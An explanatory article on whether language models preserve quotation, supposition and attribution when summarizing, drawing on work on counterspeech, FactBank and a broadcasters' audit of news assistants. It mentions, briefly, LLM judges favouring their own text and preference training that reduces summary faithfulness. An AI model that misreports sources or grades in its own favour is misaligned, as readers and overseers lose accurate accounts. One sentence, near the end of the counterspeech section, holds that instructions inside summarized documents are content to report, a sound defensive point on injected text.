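# Do language models keep track of whether a text is quoting, pretending, supposing or reporting when they summarize it?

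## What is representational stance, and how can a summary get it wrong?

Representational stance is how a text presents a piece of content, whether as the author's own report of what happened or as something quoted, believed, supposed, planned, imagined, staged, joking or figurative. Readers pick it up from small cues such as "she said", "if", "in the drill" or a satire label. A summary has to be short, and these cues are easy to cut. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarize news, meetings, medical notes and legal files for people who may never open the original. Researchers have studied whether the models keep these cues or replace them with equivalents, though piecemeal and under several names.

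Take an invented news item:

> The town held a safety drill at its dam on Tuesday. In the drill, the dam "failed" at nine o'clock and the water "swept away" forty mannequins. The mayor said the real dam is safe. Engineers estimate that 2,000 homes would flood if the spillway jammed. One resident joked that the town would finally get a beach.

(The spillway is the channel that lets excess water past a dam.) A correct summary might run:

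> The town rehearsed a dam failure on Tuesday, with forty mannequins as the victims. The mayor said that the real dam is safe. Engineers estimate that a jammed spillway would flood 2,000 homes.

And a bad one:

> The dam failed at nine o'clock on Tuesday, sweeping away forty people and flooding 2,000 homes. Engineers said that the dam is safe. The town, which allegedly held a safety drill that day, will at last get a beach.

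No competent summarizer would make all of these mistakes at once, but packing them together makes them easier to name.

| Clause in the bad summary | What the news item has | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The dam failed at nine o'clock | It "failed" in a drill | Frame loss |
| sweeping away forty people | Mannequins stood in for people in the drill | Frame loss; the stand-in has become the thing it represented |
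| flooding 2,000 homes | An estimate of what a jammed spillway would do | Frame loss |
| Engineers said that the dam is safe | The mayor said so | Wrong holder |
| The town allegedly held a safety drill | The reporter states this outright | False framing |
| The town will at last get a beach | A resident's joke | Frame loss |

Every figure and nearly every word in the bad summary comes from the item, so someone who checked it only for invented names and numbers would find none.

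### A record for each claim

The errors are easier to define if we record four things about each claim in a text. The content is the state of affairs the claim describes. The holder is the person or body to whom the text attributes the claim. The degree of commitment is how firmly the holder presents the content as true of the actual world. The frame is whatever tells a reader that the content is not the author's literal report, and it is left empty when the author presents the content as true.

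| Content | Holder | Commitment | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town held a safety drill at its dam on Tuesday | The reporter | Certain | None (literal report) |
| The dam failed at nine o'clock | The drill's organisers | None; they staged it | "In the drill", quotation marks |
| Water swept away forty people | The drill's organisers | None; they staged it | The same, with mannequins as stand-ins |
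| The real dam is safe | The mayor | Certain | "said" |
| 2,000 homes flood | The engineers | Probable, given a jammed spillway | "estimate", "if" |
| The town gets a beach | A resident | None; it was a joke | "joked" |

In the second row, the quotation marks around "failed" involve the distinction between use and mention, or between using a word to talk about a thing and talking about the word itself. The phrase "in the drill" requires the reader to do what theorists of pretence call quarantine, which means following the story of the flood without coming to believe that there was one.

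The table leaves some records out. In "The mayor said that the real dam is safe", the reporter also claims that the mayor said it, and that claim is literal report. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) analyzes a sentence with the same structure, in which a company "said it is phasing out legacy routers". The writer treats it as a fact that the company said this. The phasing out is true from the company's point of view but unknown from the writer's, so one event has two labels.

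Most of this record comes from earlier work on language processing. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) describes a 2004 scheme in which an opinion has a topic, a holder, a claim and sometimes a sentiment. *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues, 2022) uses a triple of source, event and label. The labels come from FactBank, a collection of English news sentences that experts marked up by hand. They show whether the source affirms or denies the event, and whether it does so as possible, probable or certain. A further label covers sources that are uncommitted.

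In one of their examples, a single sentence needs twelve labels, one for each pairing of four sources with three events. An author reports that the *Congressional Quarterly* hinted that Senator Mitch McConnell said Barack Obama did not listen to Republican ideas. The author is certain that the magazine gave the hint, the magazine treats it as probable that McConnell made the remark, and McConnell flatly denies that Obama listened. Most of the other labels are for pairs where the source has no view on the event, such as the author on whether Obama listened.

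The fourth field, the frame, is an addition to the FactBank scale, which could rate both a resident who jokes about a beach and one who doesn't know whether there will be a beach as uncommitted. A summarizer has to tell them apart, because "residents are unsure about a beach" would misreport the joke.

### Three kinds of stance error

We can check a statement in the summary for a stance error by comparing it with the source record that has the same content. The statement is a stance error if its frame or holder differs from the record's.

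Frame loss occurs when a summary presents framed content as a literal report. The bad summary did this to the drill, the estimate and the joke. A summary that said "The dam is safe" without mentioning the mayor would do it too. That last case could also be called a change of holder, from the mayor to the reporter, but then the same error would count twice. The term "wrong holder" is better kept for a summary that attributes a claim to a person or body who did not make it. This error can be serious even when it looks small. A mayor's assurance about a dam carries different weight from an engineer's, and a reader of the summary can't tell that one has been substituted for the other.

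False framing is the opposite error, in which a summary presents a literal report as fiction, hypothesis or mere allegation. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) use two labels for this error in their classification of the ways models misreport a source. One covers hedging, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". The other covers summaries that recast the whole source as fictional, satirical or hypothetical, and the researchers added it only after they saw Anthropic's Claude Sonnet do this.

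The three names do not cover every error. "A resident proposed a beach" turns a joke into a plan, which is a stance error even though the content stays inside a frame. Other errors change only the commitment field. "Engineers are certain that 2,000 homes would flood if the spillway jammed" keeps the holder and the condition but overstates the confidence. This is unfaithful, and it gets closer to frame loss as the hedge gets weaker. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a work on detecting model errors, describes how to create test documents full of qualifiers, and its example of a damaging omission is "may acquire" becoming "will acquire".

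Researchers have described all of these errors before, but have usually grouped them with other kinds. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) plants errors in correct statements to train and test fact-checking models. One of its methods turns "The company forecast growth" into "The company grew", which is pure frame loss. The paper classes the result as a predicate error, together with cases where one relation replaces another, so a total for predicate errors does not show how common frame loss is. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) has a category called decontextualization, which includes both presenting hypothetical scenarios as facts and leaving out background information. It treats decontextualization as a reason why a summary is hard to grade, separate from plain error.

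In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found the same gap in a newsroom test. In July and August 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about the legal fight over TikTok, with up to 300 documents as the source. The tools seldom invented people or figures. A more typical error was to present a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok, a pattern the researchers call attribution drift. They used an existing list of error types, and nearly everything they found fell under "miscellaneous". Their sample of 40 answers on one topic, coded by one person, is too small to give a rate, but it shows that the error occurs in ordinary use and that a standard list had no proper place for it.

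*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for summaries of conversations that covers something close to the three kinds. One question is whether each statement, proposal and decision is attributed to the participant who made it. Another is whether the summary has turned suggestions, tentative plans and open issues into firm decisions or facts, "and vice versa". Those last three words extend the question to false framing as well as frame loss.

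### Omissions, inventions and falsehoods

The correct summary of the dam item leaves out the joke about a beach. This is not a stance error, because the summary then contains no statement about a beach whose frame or holder could be wrong. Graders have long scored omissions separately from inaccuracies. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people rate coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary contains, and accuracy, meaning how far the source supports what is there. A summary that kept the engineers' estimate and dropped the mayor's assurance would be lopsided, which is a fault of coverage. Dropping the words "in the drill" while keeping the failure is a stance error, because the summary still contains the claim but has lost its frame.

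Inventing facts is a different fault. If a summary said the dam failed "after a week of heavy rain", the rain would be invented, because the source never mentions it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls this an extrinsic hallucination. A hallucination is any part of a summary that the source does not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material that is in the source. For example, one system in the study was given an article that named Sadiq Khan as a candidate's likely rival, and it described Khan as a "former London mayor". Stance errors are mostly intrinsic, because the content is in the source and only its standing has changed.

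A stance error can also be a true statement, because faithfulness is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is true. If the mayor is wrong and the dam has a crack, "The mayor said that the real dam is safe" is still a faithful summary, and "The dam has a crack" is true but unfaithful. If the dam really is safe, "The dam is safe" is true but still frame loss, because the reporter never vouched for the claim. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between factuality and faithfulness, with the example of a summary in which a regulator rejects a vaccine that it approves in the article.

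Researchers disagree about how strictly a summary must follow its source. Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions from background knowledge if they improved the summary, as when one system correctly supplied the year of an election that its source left out. Koupaee and colleagues count a summary as faithful only if it follows from the source. The strict rule is safer for stance, because a summary that drops "the mayor said" presents the mayor's claim as the reporter's own, even if there is good reason to believe the claim.

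The word "stance" also has an established meaning in language processing that is easy to confuse with this one. Stance detection means finding out whether a writer is for or against something, such as a politician or a border policy. The usual labels, according to Daffara and colleagues, are against, neutral and in favour. For the dam item, stance detection would mean finding out whether the reporter approves of the drill. The epistemic stance that Gupta and colleagues study is closer to representational stance, because it concerns what a source takes to be true.

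### How a language model writes and grades a summary

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a source and an instruction to summarize it, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This loop has no separate step for recording holders and frames. If the model keeps track of them, it does so in the internal calculations that set the probabilities, and it has to learn this in training.

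Training comes in stages. In pre-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad information and a grasp of context. Post-training is everything after that, in the usage of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An important part of it uses human preferences, and summarization was one of the tasks on which researchers worked the method out. Stiennon and colleagues, at the company OpenAI, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers by making this quantity small:

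loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) )

Here x is the post, r is the score that the reward model gives a summary, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score rises relative to the other's. The last step trains the summarizing model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. A newer family of methods, which includes direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the summarizer directly on the preference pairs.

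Such training uses only people's preferences between summaries. The OpenAI team told its graders to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read nothing else, and a grader who noticed a missing "if" would presumably have marked the summary down. But the comparison doesn't score frames or holders separately, so training doesn't penalize a stance error that graders overlook. Training on preferences can also reduce faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues trace much of the misreporting they measured to this stage.

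Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* calls these models "reasoning systems" and their written steps "chains of thought". Before writing the summary, such a model can note in its chain of thought that the flood was a drill. It can also conclude there that the source must be a spoof.

Researchers increasingly use models to grade summaries too. An LLM judge is a language model that receives a source, a summary and instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used both human raters and LLM judges to compare human-written summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters ranked the human-written summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases, and LLM judges did so in 70 to 95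 percent. The human raters also found the human-written summaries more faithful and informative on average, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. The study measured faithfulness with a single score from 1 to 5, which would fall whether a summary invented a name or failed to show that a claim was only quoted or supposed. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap between human and model summaries comes from errors of stance.

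LLM judges tend to favour text that resembles their own, so Liu and colleagues threw out each model's marks for its own summaries. The order in which judges receive the candidates can also bias them. Koupaee and colleagues add that fluent writing often leads such judges to miss errors. This matters for stance because a sentence that has lost its frame usually reads more smoothly than the original.

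## Can models tell words that are used from words that are only mentioned?

Quotation marks are the most visible frame a text can have, so quotation looks like an easy case for a model keeping track of stance. Logicians distinguish strictly between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes "Jim went to Paris" uses the word "Jim" to talk about a man, while someone who writes "'Jim' has three letters" only mentions the word. In a 1940 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), the philosopher W. V. Quine described a whole quotation as a single sign "whose parts count for no more than serifs or syllables". On this view, the orator's name in "'Cicero' has six letters" matters no more than the verb "let" inside "letters".

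We can test whether a word is used or mentioned by replacing it with a synonym. If we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", "My uncle is a bachelor" stays true, but "'Bachelor' has eight letters" becomes false. This matters for summaries because a summarizer paraphrases nearly everything. It can reword a mayor's claim, but if it changes the words inside quotation marks, it may report something the mayor never said.

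### Where quotation marks fail as a guide

People often mention words without marking them. For example, "My name is Donald" is about a name, but people don't add "quote, unquote" when they say it aloud. In print, italics, bold type or indentation can replace quotation marks.

Quotation marks can also appear around words that are not being mentioned. The encyclopedia's example is a packet in a shoe box with the warning "Do not 'eat'!", where the marks only add emphasis. Writers also put quotation marks around a word they use but don't fully endorse, such as "failed" in the dam item.

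The hardest cases use and mention the same words at once. The philosopher Donald Davidson discussed sentences like this one: Quine said that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature". The writer uses the last five words to report Quine's claim and also mentions them, to show that Quine chose them. Philosophers call this mixed quotation, and it is common in newspapers. A summarizer that shortens such a sentence has to preserve both the claim and the wording, which can come from different people. Suppose one person calls a film a "total snooze" and another replies that the critic Pauline Kael said this "total snooze" is a defining moment in American cinema. The reply names only Kael, but the words in quotation marks are the first person's. A summary in which Kael calls the film a snooze would attribute that person's opinion to her.

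The rule that quotations keep the exact wording has exceptions. A writer can report in English that Kant said concepts without intuition "are empty", although Kant wrote in German. Pronouns inside quotation marks keep the speaker's point of view. When a reporter writes that an agreement was, in Alan Greenspan's words, "quite a surprise to both of us", "us" means Greenspan and one other person, not the reporter. A summarizer that removes the quotation marks also has to change "us".

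### What a reader has to recover

The encyclopedia sorts theories of quotation into five families and reports that philosophers have reached no consensus. The differences between the theories that matter for summaries concern what a reader must understand from a quotation.

If a quotation is simply a name for a string of words, as in Quine's remark, the reader only has to work out which words it names. (Philosophers dispute whether Quine really held this theory.) But mixed quotation then makes no sense. If we gave the quoted words another name, say Ted, the sentence above would become "Quine said that quotation Ted". Theories that build the name from smaller names, or on which the quotation marks just return the expression between them, have much the same problem.

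Davidson's own theory treats quotation marks as a kind of pointing. The marks point at some words, and the sentence can also use those words with their ordinary meaning, so the reader can recover both the claim and the wording. The theory has trouble with "My name is Donald", which mentions a name without quotation marks. Davidson's defenders reply that the marks are present in the sentence's underlying logical form, or that cases without marks need a separate theory.

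Corey Washington and Paul Saka instead treat mentioning as something a speaker does with words, and quotation marks as an aid to noticing it. The reader has to work out the speaker's intention whether or not there are marks. Critics object that this gives speakers too much freedom, since it is hard to say what stops a quoted word from meaning anything associated with it. Still, their view seems the most realistic of the theories as a description of a summarizer's task, because so many mentions in chats and transcripts have no marks.

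Another objection is that use and mention overlap. Even in "'Bachelor' has eight letters", the writer in some sense uses the word, to refer to itself, and mixed quotation plainly both uses and mentions the quoted words. Any test that makes a model choose between "use" and "mention" will therefore include some texts with no single right answer. For summaries, a better question is whether the writer vouches for the content. This question has an answer even for mixed quotation. In "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'", the writer vouches that Quine said this, but not that it is true.

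### Mentioned words in ordinary text

Philosophers mostly made up their own examples of mentioned language. Wilson looked for real ones, in work that began with a 2010 paper. *A Computational Theory of the Use-Mention Distinction in Natural Language* (Wilson, 2011) defines mentioned language as words, letters, sounds or longer stretches of text that someone produces to draw attention to their linguistic properties. Wilson turned this definition into a step-by-step labelling procedure and used it to build three collections of examples, starting with a pilot study on Wikipedia. Wilson also measured how far human readers agreed on the labels.

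The project was meant to improve conversational computer systems. People often mention words in conversation to introduce a new term, ask for a spelling or repeat something the other person missed. A system that can't recognize this will mistake a correction for a new request.

Wilson found that quotation marks and italics are a poor basis for detecting mentioned words, because writers omit them in many settings and also use them for other purposes, such as emphasis. In speech, pauses and gestures mark mentions only approximately, and they are easily lost in transcripts, including those of meetings that models are asked to summarize. Wilson's detection method therefore relied on sentence structure and the vocabulary people use to talk about language. In "The word cat has three letters", for example, the phrase "the word" shows that "cat" is being mentioned. The rules worked well on common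 patterns, but in 2011, long before large language models, Wilson expected that computers would be unable to detect the full range of mentions for the foreseeable future.

### The counterspeech experiments

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) appear to have run the first direct test on large language models, in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Counterspeech means replies that dispute hateful or false posts, often repeating the words they reject. For example, one reply to a post calling the COVID-19 vaccine an experimental gene therapy begins, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate."

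This is a looser notion of mention than Quine's, because the reply is about a claim and would make the same point if the claim were worded differently. The researchers deliberately included language that a writer attributes to someone else, so their test is closer to what a summarizer has to do.

They had four hypotheses:

- Models fail to tell use from mention in counterspeech.
- This failure affects the detection of hate speech and misinformation.
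- What a detector lets through depends on the groups and topics a text names, and on how strongly its author disagrees with the words mentioned.
- Teaching models the distinction reduces the errors.

The dataset contained 1,826 pairs of a post and its reply. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to vaccine misinformation came from social media users and recruited participants. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Two annotators checked 160 of the texts by hand and found that the posts always used the problematic language and the replies always mentioned it.

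The researchers ran two tasks on three OpenAI models. In one, the model read definitions of use and mention and then labelled a text A or B. In the other, it decided whether a text was hateful or, for the vaccine texts, misinformation. A perfect model would flag every post and no replies. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Model and topic | Took a reply for use | Took a post for mention | Took a reply for harmful | Took a post for harmless |
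|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, hate speech | 18 | 15 | 26 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hate speech | 7 | 20 | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-4, hate speech | 20 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, misinformation | 34 | 40 | 26 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, misinformation | 8 | 50 | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-4, misinformation | 23 | 4 | 10 | 8 |

GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it misclassified about a fifth of the replies as use. In a summary, this mistake would lead to frame loss or naming the wrong holder. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended toward the opposite error and misclassified half of the false vaccine posts as mention, which in a summary would be closer to false framing. Older classifiers built for the purpose could be much worse. One fake news detector flagged 98 percent of the replies to misinformation, apparently because it flagged almost everything.

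The link between the two tasks is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When GPT-4 had mistaken a reply for use, it called the reply harmful 16 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when it had labelled the reply correctly. For hate speech alone, the figures were 12.5 and 7 percent, a difference that could be chance. A confusing reply might also cause both errors without one leading to the other. In the other 84 percent of mislabelled cases, GPT-4 still recognized that the reply was harmless. Some of the labelling errors may reflect trouble with the terms "use" and "mention", or with answering in one letter, rather than a failure to see which side the reply's author was on.

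The third hypothesis was better supported. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 percent of the replies that defended Jewish people, 9 percent of those about people of colour and about 1 percent of those about women. Among the vaccine replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to flag those with words such as "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA", and tended not to flag those with strong words of rejection such as "fake" and "lying". A calm correction was therefore more likely to be flagged than an angry one. This is a problem for summarization because most of the sources people want summarized are calm.

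GPT-4 flagged 25 percent of the vaccine replies that contained quotation marks and 10 percent of the rest. The researchers suggest that people who quote word for word tend to be quoting harsher language. The percentages seem to come from very few replies with quotation marks, perhaps 20 on vaccines and seven on hate speech, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But there is no sign here that the models treated quotation marks as reliable evidence that words were only being mentioned.

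### Prompts that reduced the errors

The researchers tried three versions of the harm detection prompt to teach models the distinction. One added sample posts and replies with the right answers. Another added an instruction that text quoting or paraphrasing hateful language to rebut it is not hateful. The third included both the samples and the instruction, defined use and mention, and had the model reason step by step about whether the text used or mentioned hateful language before answering.

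With the fullest prompt, GPT-4's false alarm rate on replies fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 percent for misinformation. The share of harmful posts it caught fell by only about two percentage points in each case. The samples alone, or the instruction alone, helped less. GPT-3.5 Turbo also flagged fewer replies with the fullest prompt, but its correct detections of misinformation fell by more than a quarter, so it seems to have become more lenient in general.

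These gains show that GPT-4 could act on the distinction when it was pointed out. They are weaker evidence that it learned anything about mention, because the prompt also stated the policy that rebuttals are not hateful. A model that already recognized rebuttals, but had no clear rule on whether repeating a slur was allowed, would improve just as much. A summarizer doesn't have to decide whether a text breaks a rule, so the effect may not carry over to summaries.

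The study has no human scores for comparison, and its models are now several generations old, so it is best read as a record of what models did in early 2024.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested the same distinction with HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that includes rebuttals such as one calling anybody who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Llama-3-8B, the best of their three models overall, got 94 percent of the rebuttals wrong. That is ten times GPT-4's error rate in the counterspeech experiments, but the comparison is rough because the sentences are different, the model is small, and it also tended to flag other kinds of harmless text.

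Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, extended this kind of test to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They too report that models struggled with counterspeech.

In a September 2026 test, *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj isolate the distinction more carefully. They wrote matched sentences about insults to women in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The central set has 72 pairs. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur, hidden behind the same placeholder, so a program can't succeed by spotting the word. A program gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. This is stricter than ordinary accuracy, under which a program that gave every sentence the same label would score 50 percent. The best simple classifier, which only weighs words and strings of letters, labelled 93 percent of the sentences correctly but only 82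 percent of the pairs.

An unnamed frontier language model labelled all 416 test sentences correctly. But it had helped to create the test and had seen the design, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as an optimistic upper limit. They also found a misleading perfect score on an older data set, where a rule with no learning scored 100 percent because whoever had censored the slurs had put placeholders only in the misogynistic comments.

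Their labels also pose a problem for studying summaries. The main example of a misogynistic "use" translates as "She was called [SLUR]", and it is paired with "Calling a woman [SLUR] is wrong". By Quine's standard the first sentence is also a mention, since it reports what somebody called her. The language model itself marked two such patterns, in which someone reports a slur without condemning it, as borderline. So the test measures whether a model detects condemnation. The counterspeech experiments have a similar limit, because every mention in them is a rebuttal. A news report usually repeats a claim without taking sides, so the model must rely on a "said" or a pair of quotation marks instead of words of disapproval.

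The strongest models of late 2026 probably no longer mistake as many as a fifth of rebuttals for use. The perfect score on the Hinglish test is limited evidence for this. As for how models distinguish use from mention, *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists as a research question whether the distinction can be traced to a model's internal representations.

### A rebuttal summarized as the claim it rejects

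All of these tests asked for a label, and a summary asks for more, because the model has to restate the author's position in fewer words. Take another invented text, a post by someone who took part in the dam drill:

> People are sharing a claim that the town "poisoned the reservoir" on Tuesday. Nobody poisoned anything. I was on the drill team, and we put green dye in the water to follow the current. Plumbers use the same dye to find leaks.

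| Possible summary | Assessment |
|---|---|
| A member of the drill team denied a claim that the town poisoned the reservoir, and said that the team had put dye in the water. | Faithful |
| A member of the drill team said that the town had poisoned the reservoir. | Wrong holder |
| The town poisoned its reservoir on Tuesday. | Frame loss |
| A member of the drill team responded to a claim that the town had poisoned the reservoir. | No stance error, but it omits the denial |
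| A member of the drill team said that the team had put green dye in the water. | Faithful, though it omits the claim about poison |

The second summary does the most damage because it presents the person who corrected the rumour as someone with inside knowledge who confirms it. A check for invented facts would flag little in it, as with the bad summary of the drill.

The fourth summary is harder to judge. Like the post, it doesn't attribute the claim to anyone in particular, and it never states that the claim is true. But a reader would think the matter was open. A summary can leave a joke out of a news item without harm, but if it repeats the false claim from a rebuttal and leaves out the "no", it omits the point of the post. The fifth summary may be the safest short version because it doesn't repeat the claim.

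Deleting the last sentence of the post makes the task harder. The author's explanation about the dye still implies that nobody poisoned the water, but without an explicit denial, the summarizer has to infer the author's position. In 2024, GPT-4 was more likely to misjudge mild corrections like this.

The same principle covers documents that contain instructions, which a summarizer should report as part of the content and not obey.

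## Do summaries keep claims attached to the people who made them?

A reply that rebuts a slur has one author, and a model only has to work out whether that author endorses the slur. News stories and meeting notes are harder because one sentence can report what several people claim or believe, and the writer may agree with none of them. Researchers call this nested belief or nested factuality.

Experts marked up the news sentences in FactBank by hand to record who claims what. The annotator first finds the events in a sentence, then the sources, which always include the author and can include others introduced by words such as "said", "believed" or "estimated". The annotator then labels each event from each source's point of view. In the router example from Murzaku and Rambow, "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", a summary that drops "said it" changes the author's label for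 the phasing out from "unknown" to "true", which is frame loss.

A claim can pass through several people before it reaches the reader. Suppose a reporter writes, "The mayor said the engineers had told her that the spillway was sound." The reporter vouches only for the mayor's remark, the mayor vouches for the engineers' remark, and the engineers vouch for the spillway. The summary "Engineers said that the spillway was sound" leaves out the mayor. It presents her account of the engineers' opinion as established, although the reporter never heard from them. This is also frame loss, but a check that only looked for attributions would miss it because the summary still contains one.

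### Seven models on FactBank

In early 2025, Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on 280 FactBank sentences with 1,326 entries. The tests were zero-shot, so the models got instructions but no training on the task. In one setup, the model found the events, sources and labels by itself. In the other, called hybrid, a smaller program trained on FactBank marked the events first, and the language model then found the sources and labels.

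An answer counted as correct only if its source, event and label all matched an entry in the annotators' key. The score, known as F1, is

F1 = 2 × matching entries / (entries in the model's answer + entries in the key)

and the table gives it as a percentage for the hybrid setup, which worked better for every model.

| Model | Author's own commitments | Commitments of nested sources |
|---|---|---|
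| o1 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 75.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 66.0 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65.3 | 18.2 |

OpenAI's o1 did best on the author's commitments, beating the best earlier system by 2.3 points, even though researchers had trained that system on FactBank. On nested sources, the highest score was 25.3, from DeepSeek R1. These results may mean that models can identify what the author claims but often fail to identify what other people in the text claim. If so, we would expect summaries to attribute many claims to the wrong people.

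The score is a poor measure of that, though, because exact matching also penalizes mistakes unrelated to stance. FactBank reduces every source to a single word, and the word for Trurit Inc. is "Inc." A model that answers "Trurit" has identified the right company but still gets an F1 of zero for that entry. Murzaku and Rambow therefore had GPT-4o convert the names into FactBank's format before scoring, which raised R1's nested score from 17.5 to 25.3. When they also gave GPT-4o the correct names to compare with, the score reached only 27.1, so most of the remaining errors have some other cause.

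Missed events are a more likely explanation, but they can't account for most of the gap unless events inside reported claims are much harder to spot than other events. FactBank has complicated rules about which words count as events, and nouns such as "acquisition" are easy to overlook. But the author score also depends on finding events, and R1 scored 77.6 on it. The specialized event finder also raised author scores by an average of 5.9 points and nested scores by only 2.0.

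Murzaku and Rambow also sorted R1's nested errors by type. In the largest group, 123 errors, the model gave the wrong source. It missed events in 77 cases. Another 126 errors were wrongly added events or wrong labels. The main text lists 73 added events and 53 wrong labels, but the appendix reverses those numbers.

The model's most common source error was to name the author where the annotators had named someone in the text. This is the closest thing in the data to frame loss. In 13 other cases, the annotators' source was the pronoun "it", and the model tended to name the company or body that "it" stood for, which is what a good summarizer should do. Some of the label errors are also debatable. FactBank labels the event in "Mary said it will happen" as unknown even from Mary's point of view, because the event is in the future. A model that answers "true" is marked wrong, though many readers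 would agree with that answer.

The score of 25.3 suggests that the models of early 2025 had real trouble linking claims to sources, since the wrong source was their most frequent error even after the names had been converted. But it doesn't mean that models lose the source of three claims out of four. A cleaner test would supply the event and the source and ask only for the label. It would also need human scores for comparison, which Murzaku and Rambow don't report.

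### What journalists found in news answers

Labelling sentences for a corpus is an unusual task, and a model might do it badly but still write good summaries. The largest body of evidence about ordinary use comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Sourcing problems were the most common, such as a link that didn't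 support the claim beside it.

For stance, journalists mainly judged whether an answer made clear what was opinion and what was fact. They also judged whether it attributed opinions to the right people, so the result mixes frame loss with misattribution. They found significant problems in 6 percent of answers (176) and smaller ones in another 474. The rate of significant problems was similar across the four assistants but ranged from 1 to 17 percent across broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so the counts ranged from one or two answers to about 20. Differences in language, sources and the journalists' strictness could all have contributed.

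Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in the interview Copilot used as its source. Copilot also told Radio-Canada that US tariffs were equivalent to those of its trading partners and took account of subsidies and taxes. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected. The summary should have attributed the explanation to the White House even if it was correct, and the economists' objections were an additional reason to do so.

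In another case, ChatGPT said President Zelensky had called a minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, had said this, and the article ChatGPT cited correctly attributed the words to her. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with the quotations, but this figure also includes altered and invented wording, so it doesn't show how often answers named the wrong speaker.

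### Broadcasters as holders of views they only reported

The broadcasters were especially unhappy to find themselves credited with other people's opinions:

| Broadcaster | What the assistant wrote | Whose view it was |
|---|---|---|
| SVT (Sweden) | Gemini listed SVT among the critics who say that Viktor Orbán has undermined democratic institutions | Critics whom SVT had reported on |
| ZDF (Germany) | Copilot cited "an analysis by ZDFheute" for the claim that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles | Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London |
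| VRT (Belgium) | Gemini wrote that, according to VRT, the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia | Tom Simonts, a financial economist |
| CBC (Canada) | Gemini wrote that CBC "emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires | Unclear; CBC found such statements only in interviews with experts |

These errors are easy to make because a news organization has two roles in its stories. It makes the claims its reporters state outright, so "according to ZDF" is a proper attribution for the date of a fire. But it only publishes an expert's opinion that appears in the same article. A model that adds "according to ZDF" to every claim will attribute the facts correctly but misattribute the opinions, and its summary will look well sourced throughout.

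Perplexity attributed a denial to a source that had never made one. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it found nothing about this on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. In answer to the same question, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio show as fact.

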